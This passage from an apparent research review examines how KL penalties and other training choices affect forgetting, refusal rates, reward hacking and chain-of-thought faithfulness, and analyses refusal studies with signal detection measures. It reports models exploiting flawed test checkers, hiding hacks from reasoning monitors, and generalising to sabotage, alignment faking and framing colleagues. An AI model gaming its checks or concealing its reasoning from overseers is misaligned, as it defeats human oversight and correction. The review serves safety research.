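This is direct evidence that a KL penalty can protect behavior outside the training task. But the data were deliberately bad, each result comes from a single run, and the training was supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with a sound checker would not push a model toward bad advice in this way.

The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented a task in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy on the swapped versions to between 30% and 38%, but with a KL coefficient of 0.1 it stayed at 0% or 1%. On questions in Faroese, which was probably rare in the model's training data, the penalty raised accuracy slightly, from 41.6% to 44.6%. The penalty seems to interfere most when a task contradicts something the model already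 does confidently, as swapped arithmetic does.

They also varied β in reinforcement learning, training a 3B model on grade-school mathematics with three random seeds for each setting. Accuracy was 66% before training. After training, it was 61% with β at 1.0, 78% at 0.3, 88% at 0.1 and 91% with no penalty. Loosening the constraint clearly allowed a capability gain, but the researchers did not report harmful behavior for these runs. If they had, the experiment would have been close to the one this question needs.

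In another method, Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary, well-behaved examples into the 7B model's training data, choosing ones to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell to 1.0%, lower than with the penalty at 0.1, and the model learned the trained field as well as it did without protection. The method therefore improved the tradeoff between these two measures, whereas changing the penalty's coefficient only exchanges one for the other. However, about 13% of the answers to unrelated questions were incoherent, compared with about 1% under the penalty. On a 32B model, adding 5% of such data protected less well than the penalty did, and matching the penalty took more data.

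Together with the 50 safety examples used by Yong and Bach, this suggests that a developer who drops the KL penalty can often replace its protection. A score gained by loosening the penalty is more convincing if the developer has added such examples and tested whether they worked.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, both with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). They then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two sets of safety prompts. Removing the penalty left the balance between gains on the trained task and drops on the others about the same, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following.

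This is the most relevant evidence that removing the penalty may do little harm, but the average could hide a loss of safety. Each model was evaluated on five other tasks, two of them on safety. With the penalty in place, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 3.4 points on these tasks after learning to follow instructions. That could be a small loss on every task, or a 17-point loss on one safety set and no loss elsewhere. Reporting the safety sets separately, with and without the penalty, would show whether removing it reduces safety and would require no extra training.

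### Whether drift predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues argue that the training data keeps the model close to its starting point, which would explain why removing the penalty often does little damage. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just written, so training mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives. Supervised fine-tuning pulls it toward text from elsewhere. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on other tasks fell by 38.5 points after supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge but did not fall after reinforcement learning on it. When the researchers had models generate new fine-tuning examples at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. The difference in training data may also help explain why supervised fine-tuning did so much more damage in the comparison by Cho and colleagues.

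In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) go further and propose that a model's drift from the original predicts forgetting, whatever the training method. They trained dozens of versions of a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, with no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning runs. They then compared the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task with the loss of accuracy on older tasks. A curve based on KL divergence alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a toy experiment with a small image classifier.

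The toy experiment also separated the effect of drift from that of the training method. The task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many different policies were equally accurate. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the correct labels that required the least drift for supervised fine-tuning, the classifier forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, which limits forgetting, but supervised fine-tuning can do the same with suitable data.

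Chen and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. Among their supervised runs, higher divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. A small Llama model fine-tuned on general knowledge lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39 when it learned from its own earlier answers, and 28.9 points at a divergence of 48 when it learned from a larger model's answers. A developer loosening β could use the divergence on the training task to decide when to stop only if it reliably tracked the loss of refusals.

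This kind of monitoring may be especially likely to miss a loss of refusals. The older tasks in the language-model experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues covered knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, but not harmful requests. The models that Yong and Bach tested could usually still recognize a request as harmful when they helped with it, so a test of retained knowledge could have missed the problem.

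## Tests of reward hacking and of the written reasoning

A model can keep refusing dangerous requests and still cheat on its own training tasks. To measure cheating, researchers usually train a model against a checker with a known flaw and count how often the model exploits it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), for example, trained a model to repair faulty code and rewarded it only for passing a visible set of tests. The model's pass rate on those tests soon approached 100%, but its pass rate on hidden tests leveled off at about 32%. The model increasingly wrote a lookup table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code.

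Loosening a constraint could change how often a model hacks its reward. It could also change whether the model's written reasoning mentions the exploit, which matters for detecting it. Most of the evidence on both points concerns the KL penalty.

### Whether the KL penalty prevents hacking

The penalty does little to prevent reward hacking. When Liu and colleagues used a judge that scored without reasoning first, policies hacked the reward in similar ways at every penalty weight β they tried, from 0 to 0.1.

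A penalty can preserve hacking that training would have reduced. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty lowered the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 10 points, and accuracy reached 97.8%. With a penalty of β = 0.3, the share of hacks did not fall and accuracy was 82.1%. The reweighting formula predicts this, because the penalty holds the model to the reference policy's mix of honest and dishonest passing answers. This helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. Under other conditions in the same study, hacks completely replaced honest answers and accuracy fell to zero, so the original mix would have been far better.

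### The UK AISI experiments

Developers who can't prevent every hack can try to detect hacks by reading the model's reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a second language model can do this reading. On coding tasks, a monitor that saw the reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs, even when it was weaker than the model it monitored. But training a model to satisfy such a monitor can teach it to leave evidence of hacking out of its reasoning. Many researchers therefore advise developers not to reward or penalize the reasoning.

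A KL penalty may do so unintentionally. In June 2026, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning.) They trained open-weight models on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The instructions described three flaws in the checker and asked the model not to exploit them, but the reward depended only on passing the tests and putting the reasoning in the required format.

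The researchers trained the model with DAPO and added back the KL penalty that DAPO normally omits. They compared a penalty weight (β) of 0.02 with a weight of 0 and kept everything else the same. A language model then judged whether the reasoning matched the code that followed. Reasoning counted as unfaithful if the trained model hacked without mentioning it, or planned a hack and then wrote honest code.

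Models learned to hack with and without the penalty. Across three random seeds of Olmo-3-32B, the penalized runs consistently had less faithful reasoning. A penalized model would typically write as if it were working on the problem and then submit a hack. For Qwen-2.5-32B, which had one seed, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

The models never really learned to solve these problems, so the higher test scores were not a capability gain at either setting. A developer could not have learned what the penalty had changed from either the score or the rate of hacking. The team had not expected the mismatch and noticed it only by reading the models' outputs.

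The team looked more closely at the GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already trained to reason, and found that they had learned to write two separate pieces of reasoning in a row and to describe the hack in one of them. A monitor that reads only the other piece would classify such a model as unfaithful.

### How the penalty can hide a hack

UK AISI's explanation is that the penalty works as a hidden reward for reasoning that resembles the reference policy's. A KL penalty covers every token the model writes, including the reasoning. On average, it is equivalent to adding this amount to the reward for each token:

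−β ln(new probability / reference probability)

The reference policy's reasoning is mostly about solving the problem, so a sentence such as "I'll end the program before the tests run" has a low probability under that policy and lowers the total.

The penalty contributes only about 2% to 3% of the training loss in these runs, but it can still determine what the reasoning looks like if nothing else in training counteracts it. Passing the tests earned 4 points whether or not the model had mentioned the hack. Suppose the reference policy would describe a hack once in 1,000 attempts, and the trained model always does. The drift in the reasoning is then ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which subtracts 0.14 points at β = 0.02. A model that hacks without describing it avoids that deduction and still gets the 4 points.

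The result should differ if the model has to work out the hack in writing. Leaving out the plan would then save 0.14 points but usually lose 4, so the model should still describe the hack in its reasoning despite the penalty. The team therefore expects hidden hacking when the checker has a flaw, the model can exploit it without written reasoning, and something in training favors reasoning that omits the hack. Without the penalty, they expect the reasoning to be faithful by default, though it may drift because nothing keeps it faithful.

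This extends a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) for predicting when training pressure on reasoning is safe. As UK AISI describes it, the framework divides the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning. The two conflict if reasoning that scores well cannot also describe the thinking needed for a high-scoring output, and the framework predicts that models will then conceal that thinking. The UK AISI runs did not explicitly reward the content of the reasoning, but the team argues that the KL penalty in effect did, and that this conflicted with the reward for passing.

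Training has a similar effect when the scoring has access to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run of this kind. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

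The theory of the KL penalty raises a difficulty for UK AISI's explanation. Under the reweighting formula, two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference policy hacks half the time after describing a hack but only once in 100,000 attempts after ordinary reasoning, and that about 98% of its rare hacks follow an open description. An ideally trained model would hack much more often, but 98% of its hacks would still follow an open description.

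This is because a hack is much less surprising after a plan to hack. For each kind of response, the drift of a model that always gives it is as follows.

| Response | Drift in the reasoning | Drift in the code | Total penalty at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the hack, then hacks | 6.9 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Reasons as usual, then hacks | 0.0 | 11.5 | 0.23 |

Over the whole response, a hidden hack incurs a larger penalty than one planned openly in the reasoning. But the team put the penalty in the training loss as a separate term, as GRPO does. In the usual version of this method, the update to a reasoning token accounts for the drift at that token but not for its effect on drift in the code that follows. The penalty on the reasoning alone is smaller when the model leaves out the plan. This could explain the result, though the researchers did not test it. Another possibility is that the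 reference policies, which were instructed not to hack, already tended to hide their rare hacks.

Subtracting the penalty from the reward for the whole response would help distinguish these explanations. Hu and colleagues compared the two ways of applying the penalty, but only on mathematics and science scores. If the loss of faithful reasoning comes from how the penalty is applied, a developer might be able to keep the penalty and avoid that loss.

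UK AISI also considered causes of unfaithful reasoning other than the penalty. A model may keep reasoning about honest solutions out of habit even as it learns to hack, which might explain Qwen's 70% rate without any penalty. The models could also have memorized the hacks, since the same three worked on every problem. But Olmo learned the same hacks without the penalty and still described them, so memorization alone cannot explain Olmo's results. The drift measurements fit the team's preferred account, since a much smaller share of the drift was in the reasoning when the reasoning was unfaithful.

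### Two attempted remedies

A developer could drop the penalty, but the penalty also helps keep reasoning readable. The UK AISI team tried two other changes.

Applying the penalty only to the final code left the model free to reason differently from the reference policy, and roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. This is evidence that pressure on the reasoning was part of the cause, but about half of the reasoning was still unfaithful.

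*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training a model against a monitor of its outputs can also make its reasoning look safe. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because the output depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. A penalty on unusual code might have a similar effect, since it favors code that looks ordinary.

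UK AISI's other remedy was to subtract half a point whenever the language model judged the reasoning unfaithful. Nearly all the reasoning then became faithful, even with the KL penalty. Half a point is small next to the 4 points for passing, but it is more than three times the 0.14 points lost by describing the hack in the example above.

The researchers were unsure whether rewarding faithfulness is wise, because the judge that supplied the training signal was also the monitor that measured the result. A model could learn to write whatever this judge rates as faithful, as policies learned to fool the judges in other experiments. A different judge, or a human reader, would give a more trusted measure. The reward also doesn't stop hacking. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* found the same with its own methods for making reasoning more faithful. Those methods left the lookup tables in place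 but made them visible in the reasoning.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to make reasoning easier to monitor without using a monitor's verdicts. They reward reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's own output, which requires no labels for bad outputs. Monitoring improved in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one trained to evade a monitor. The method also made reasoning more consistent with outputs in models whose reasoning had not deteriorated in this way. A developer could try adding this stage after training with a KL penalty, though it would have to be tested on hidden hacks like those in the UK AISI runs.

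### More visible hacks and broader misalignment

The UK AISI team gave its models tests unrelated to the training problems, such as a scenario in which the model could frame a colleague. In these tests, models that hacked with faithful reasoning behaved badly about three times as often as those that hacked with unfaithful reasoning.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) had shown that reward hacking can spread in this way. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took models that knew about certain hacks and trained them in coding environments that Anthropic had used in its real training. The models that learned to hack then misbehaved in other settings by cooperating with malicious users, sabotaging work, and pretending to be aligned. Unlike the fine-tuning data used by Kaczér and colleagues, the training contained no examples of bad advice. The misalignment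 came from a reward that the models could earn by cheating.

UK AISI hypothesizes that models generalize more widely from reward hacking when their written reasoning is faithful. If a model writes that it will ignore the instruction not to cheat, and then passes the tests by cheating, training reinforces that reasoning as well as the code, and the reasoning can apply in many other situations. A model that writes the same few lines of code out of habit may have learned little beyond those lines. Removing the KL penalty could therefore make hacks easier to catch and also lead the model to misbehave more widely, because both effects come from the model reasoning openly about cheating.

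Part of this might instead be because the KL penalty limits misalignment directly by keeping the model close to the original, as it did in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. But misalignment was also much higher when UK AISI kept the penalty and rewarded faithfulness, so the penalty did not prevent the rise. This comparison does not isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the faithful model's reasoning had also drifted further from the reference policy's. The tripling is also uncertain, because in the team's earlier runs with open models, hacking appeared consistently but the resulting misalignment varied a lot between models and tests.

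The exchange is worthwhile only if a monitor catches enough additional problems. Suppose a penalized model misbehaves on 2% of tasks outside training and its reasoning reveals 10% of these cases. A monitor that relies on the reasoning then misses misbehavior on 1.8% of tasks. If the unpenalized model misbehaves on 6% of tasks but its reasoning reveals 80% of the cases, the monitor misses misbehavior on only 1.2%. At that 6% rate, the monitor misses fewer cases with the unpenalized model as long as the reasoning reveals more than 70% of them. UK AISI measured faithfulness on the coding problems, but a model that openly describes a coding hack might be less open about framing a colleague.

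The gain in oversight is largest during training. A developer who sees a model describing an exploit can fix the checker and restart from an earlier version of the model, before the misalignment has spread. If the reasoning is unfaithful, the developer may find the exploit much later or not at all. But if no one reads the reasoning, removing the penalty adds the extra misalignment without improving oversight.

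MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the hacking, more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting each stopped the wider misalignment. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to treat hacking as breaking the rules. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a related idea. It first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, then on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that the model could pass only by exploits such as ending the program early. The documents did not protect the model against wider misalignment.

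That study also trained models in a version of the same environment with the flaws repaired. This control shows how much misalignment comes from hacking and how much from reinforcement learning in general. A similar study could train models with and without the KL penalty, on both the flawed and the repaired checker. If removing the penalty raised misalignment only with the flawed checker, the developer could fix the checker and train without the penalty.

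### Whether the same happens at leading developers

The UK AISI team calls its work preliminary and is unsure how much it matters for the largest training runs. The team used few seeds, and its three hacks were simple and worked on every problem. Real environments also contain flaws, and Anthropic's contained these three, but developers may filter out the easiest ones. Leading developers' models may also reason more faithfully to begin with.

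No one outside these companies knows how many of them use a KL penalty. Developers of open models differ. According to UK AISI, DeepSeek and Kimi include such a penalty or something equivalent, while *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent models trained without one. The Olmo results with a penalty therefore come from a setup that Olmo's own developers did not use.

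Other parts of training can also put pressure on reasoning. UK AISI mentions entropy bonuses, length penalties, and on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from another model's token probabilities on them. It is less clear that these push reasoning in any particular direction. The team argues that a company that says it does not train on its models' reasoning should also disclose such indirect pressures. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally put direct pressure on some models' reasoning by letting graders see it during training.

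A flawed checker can make a model's reasoning less informative even without any of these pressures, according to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). A developer who drops the KL penalty to keep reasoning faithful would still need to look for flaws in the checker.

Models can already use many known exploits without written reasoning. UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several environments with known flaws and asked them to find the exploits without reasoning first, which they almost always could. Harder exploits may still require written reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that models have more trouble evading a monitor when a task requires it.

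More capable models will need written reasoning for fewer exploits. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning shows. Models did better without written reasoning when pretraining had made them better at predicting text, and some architecture changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that also links better text prediction to stronger unwritten reasoning.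 UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

These trends make it risky to apply the Olmo result to a stronger model. A KL penalty could hide more hacks in such a model, because it could carry out more of them without a written plan. Removing the penalty might also help less, because the reward for passing would do less to reinforce writing the plan down. A developer would have to repeat the comparison with and without the penalty on each new model, measuring hacking, faithfulness and behavior on unrelated tasks.

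## Refusal measurements that separate willingness from judgment

A model that refuses fewer dangerous requests than before may have become worse at telling them from harmless ones, or it may only have become more willing to help with both. To tell which, researchers need to count refusals of harmless requests, preferably ones that look dangerous, as well as harmful answers. Signal detection theory converts the refusal rates for dangerous and harmless requests into discriminability (d′), which measures judgment, and the response criterion (c), which measures willingness to refuse.

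### How d′ and c work

The theory treats a model as if it scored each request for apparent danger and refused those above a threshold. Scores for harmless and harmful requests follow normal distributions with the same spread, but harmful requests have a higher average. In standard deviations, d′ is the distance between the two averages, and c is the threshold's distance above their midpoint.

Nobody has to observe the scores. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

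d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones therefore has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.

The introduction described a system that refused 95 of 100 harmful requests and 20 of 100 harmless ones. Its operator could loosen the threshold or install a better classifier.

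| System | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Looser threshold | 85% | 8% | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Better classifier | 95% | 8% | 3.05 | −0.12 |

Loosening the threshold raises c and leaves d′ almost unchanged. The better classifier raises d′ and also raises c somewhat, because the system refuses fewer requests overall.

Rearranging the formula for d′ gives H = Φ(z(F) + d′), where Φ is the inverse of z. Each value of d′ gives one curve of H against F, and the table lists H at points on three of these curves.

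| F | H when d′ = 1 | H when d′ = 2 | H when d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 48% | 83% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% | 91% |
| 10% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 20% | 56% | 88% | 98% |
| 40% | 77% | 96% | 99.7% |

Loosening a system's threshold moves it along its curve (up its column in the table), while improving its judgment moves it to a higher curve (a column further to the right).

The assumption of equal spread matters when differences in d′ are small. Suppose the harmful requests vary more in apparent danger, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, and average 3 points above the harmless ones. With the threshold 1 point above the harmless average, the model refuses 91% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, and the formula gives a d′ of 2.33. Raising the threshold to 2 points changes these rates to 75% and 2%, and d′ rises to 2.67. The model's judgment is the same in both cases,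 so loosening alone can look like a small improvement in judgment. Measuring H and F at several thresholds would show the shape of the curve.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses d′ and c to study how adding an image affects refusals. As a check that doesn't depend on the signal detection model, it also compares how many responses changed to a refusal with how many changed from one, separately for harmful and harmless requests.

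### System prompts mostly move the threshold

An operator can loosen a model's refusals without training by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested the effect of such changes on 13 models. They wrote eight types of prompt with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking about unclear ones, or offering safe alternatives. Each type came in three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named only the priority, an explicit one stated when to apply it, and the most detailed also gave a default for uncertain cases. With three wordings of each type at each level, there were 72 prompts.

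Ten open-weight models responded to 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with truly dangerous ones. The table gives the share of variation each factor explained after excluding what the other two explained, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Factor | Variation in d′ | Variation in c |
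|---|---|---|
| Model | 91% | 94% |
| Type of prompt | 8% | 29% |
| Clarity of prompt | 1% | 19% |

Average c was 0.55 when prompts told models to answer directly and 0.30 when prompts told them to refuse, and c fell in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that shift raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, with average c falling from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for the most detailed. Average d′ hardly changed, at 2.36 and 2.41.

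The type of prompt had a small effect on d′, which was 2.46 with prompts telling the model to answer directly and 2.28 with prompts telling it to ask about unclear requests. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only flat refusals and gave no credit when a model replied to a dangerous request with a clarifying question.

The models differed much more, with d′ ranging from 0.98 to 4.08. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the lowest value. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, which had a d′ of 2.29, on examples of reasoning. The drop fits the earlier evidence that such fine-tuning increases harmful compliance, and it suggests that the model became less able to discriminate as well as more willing to help. But the researchers limited the fine-tuned model to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some of its reasoning before it reached a refusal.

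Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′, 4.08, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 3.14, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.88. These comparisons deserve little weight because they rest on few requests. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the three proprietary models only 28 to 30 requests, and of the 28 that all 13 models responded to, only eight were harmful. Each request appeared with nine prompts of each type, but this repetition doesn't make the requests more varied. If a model that refused all eight harmful requests began always answering one of them, its d′ would fall by about 1.3, more than the gap between Gemini and either of the other two. The main result doesn't depend on these models, since among the ten with full data, prompt type explained 6% of the variation in d′ and 36% of the variation in c.

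A model can also have a low d′ and still recognize danger. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied usually identified a harmful request as harmful and then helped anyway. The d′ calculated from these models' refusals would be low even if the d′ calculated from a test that asked them to classify requests were high.

### Steering refusals from inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it answers. Adding a refusal vector makes the model refuse more. Researchers find this vector much as Yong and Bach found their compliance direction.

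In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived 11 such vectors from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unclear questions and of tasks that a model can't perform. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. The test set contained equal numbers of requests that the original model had handled correctly and incorrectly, so the model started out refusing 50% of both harmful and harmless requests, a d′ of zero. After strong steering, Gemma-2-9B refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones with every vector. The vectors differed mainly in how the resulting refusals were worded. Joad and colleagues compare steering to turning a single control knob, which in signal detection terms is the threshold.

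*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) tries to make steering more selective. It adjusts a refusal vector until the model's later activations resemble those of the steered model on harmful requests and those of the unsteered model on harmless ones. The paper tests this method on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and 318 harmless ones from FalseReject, a set designed to provoke over-refusal.

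They report the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer (attack success) and the share of harmless requests that got full compliance. Subtracting each from 1 gives approximate values of H and F. On Qwen2.5-7B without steering, attack success was 32.5% and full compliance was 56.3%. The plain refusal vector lowered these to 14.1% and 38.4%, while OPIUM lowered attack success to 27.5% and raised full compliance to 61.3%.

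| Qwen2.5-7B | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.5% | 43.7% | 0.61 | −0.15 |
| Plain refusal vector | 85.9% | 61.6% | 0.78 | −0.69 |
| OPIUM | 72.5% | 38.7% | 0.89 | −0.16 |

By this calculation, the plain vector mostly made the model more likely to refuse. OPIUM left c unchanged and raised d′, so the model refused fewer harmless requests and complied with fewer harmful ones.

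The evidence for this improvement is weak, however. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for OPIUM's gain over no steering runs from about −0.01 to 0.56. Its advantage over the plain vector, 0.10, could easily be due to chance. In another experiment by Aravindan and colleagues, the unsteered model had an attack success rate of 28.7% on HarmBench instead of 32.5%, and that difference alone would change its d′ by 0.11.

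The approximation matters even more. It counts any harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal, even a vague attempt to help, and it also counts partial answers to harmless requests as refusals. Most of the incomplete answers on Qwen were safe partial answers. If only direct refusals of harmless requests count, F falls to 4.7% without steering, 11.6% with the plain vector and 5.7% with OPIUM. The d′ values become 2.13, 2.27 and 2.18, so the plain vector leads instead of OPIUM. By this count, OPIUM mostly undoes the plain vector's shift in c. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain vector leads under the original definition too, with a d′ of 0.74 compared with 0.60 for OPIUM and 0.51 without steering.

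Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken refusals. When Aravindan and colleagues steered Qwen to be more willing to accept correction or shutdown, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. They didn't report how often it refused harmless requests in this experiment, so we can't tell whether the model's judgment or its threshold changed.

### Training methods that reduce over-refusal

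Developers can also try to reduce over-refusal in training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that as a model learns to refuse harmful prompts, it also refuses harmless prompts that resemble them more often. They attribute this to the two kinds of prompt producing similar gradients, so that training on one affects the other. Their method, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before the usual safety training that pushes apart the model's activations for the two kinds of prompt.

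After ordinary safety training, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 34% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, and gave safe responses to 95% of harmful prompts. With contrastive refinement, these rates were 71% and 94%. If we count every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal, d′ rose from 1.23 to 2.11 and c from −1.03 to −0.50. The model became more willing to answer, but better judgment accounts for much of the improvement. On PHTest, a larger set of harmless prompts, d′ rose less, from 2.49 to 2.90. The gain on XSTest is weaker evidence because Lu and colleagues used its harmless prompts in the contrastive stage.

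The calculation can also show better judgment when safety appears to fall. Lu and colleagues tested SCANS, an older steering method, on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. It raised compliance on OR-Bench from 72% to 87% and reduced safe responses to harmful prompts from 72% to 65%, but d′ rose from 1.17 to 1.51. If a developer could tighten this model's threshold until 72% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe again, it would refuse about 18% of the harmless prompts, compared with 28% originally. Contrastive refinement reached a higher d′ of 1.83.

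Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, instead changed the refusals in the training data. They split each one into a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, and a rationale explaining the danger. They then fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples that contained the statement, the rationale or both. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless requests after training on both parts and 71% after training on rationales alone.

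How much of this counts as better judgment depends on which harmful requests we use. The table combines refusals of XSTest's harmless requests with results on HarmBench and on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful requests | d′, both parts | d′, rationale only | c, both parts | c, rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 1.77 | 2.61 | −1.17 | −0.75 |
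| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.40 | 1.23 | −0.48 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | AdvBench | 2.30 | 2.43 | −1.18 | −0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | HarmBench | 0.78 | 1.52 | −0.42 | −0.08 |

For Llama, d′ rises by the same amount with AdvBench or HarmBench. For Mistral, the AdvBench results suggest that training on rationales mostly loosened the threshold, while the HarmBench results suggest that it greatly improved judgment. On a third set, MaliciousInstruct, Mistral's harmful compliance rose from 0% to 6%, which implies that d′ fell from about 2.6 to 2.2.

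Part of the disagreement comes from rates near 0% or 100%, where z changes quickly. Mistral's 1% compliance rate on AdvBench after training on both parts is rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. This puts d′ between 2.15 and 2.55, a wider range than the apparent gain of 0.12. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half a refusal to the count and one request to the total, but the result then depends partly on the size of the test.

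Other experiments by Kim and Kim support their explanation that stock statements teach a model to react to superficial cues. When they added the statement only to training examples containing the word "shoot", compliance with harmless requests about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. When they attached it to other words instead, compliance with those requests stayed at 88% to 90%. Even a fixed opening unrelated to refusing, which thanked the user for asking, reduced Llama's compliance on XSTest from 71% to 44%, so the repetition itself seems to be a large part of the problem.

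With rationales that explicitly named the requested action, Llama's compliance on XSTest rose further, from 71% to 80%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.77 to 0.84. Compliance on AdvBench doubled from 2% to 4%. d′ stays at about 2.6 while c rises from −0.75 to −0.45, so the better F1 score is what we would expect from a looser threshold.

### Competing rewards and combined scores

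Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model explore a harmful reading of a request before deciding how to respond. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful content in the reasoning and safety in the final answer. Combining the two rewards into one for the whole response caused harmful reasoning to keep growing and made the model less helpful on harmless prompts. Rewarding the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens separately worked better.

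Unusually, the method deliberately puts pressure on the content of a model's reasoning. A monitor for harmful intentions would presumably raise many false alarms on such a model.

Kim and Kumar summarize safety under attack and compliance with harmless requests by their quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares. Their model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for one trained without the reward for harmful reasoning. But a model with a lower score can have a higher d′. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both measures, for a d′ of 2.95, while 0.892 could mean 99% safety and 78% compliance, for a d′ of 3.10. The quadratic mean also favors imbalance. A model that refuses everything scores 0.71, slightly more than a model that gets 70% of both kinds of request right. To show that competing rewards improve judgment, the researchers would need to compare safety and compliance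 rates separately at several thresholds.

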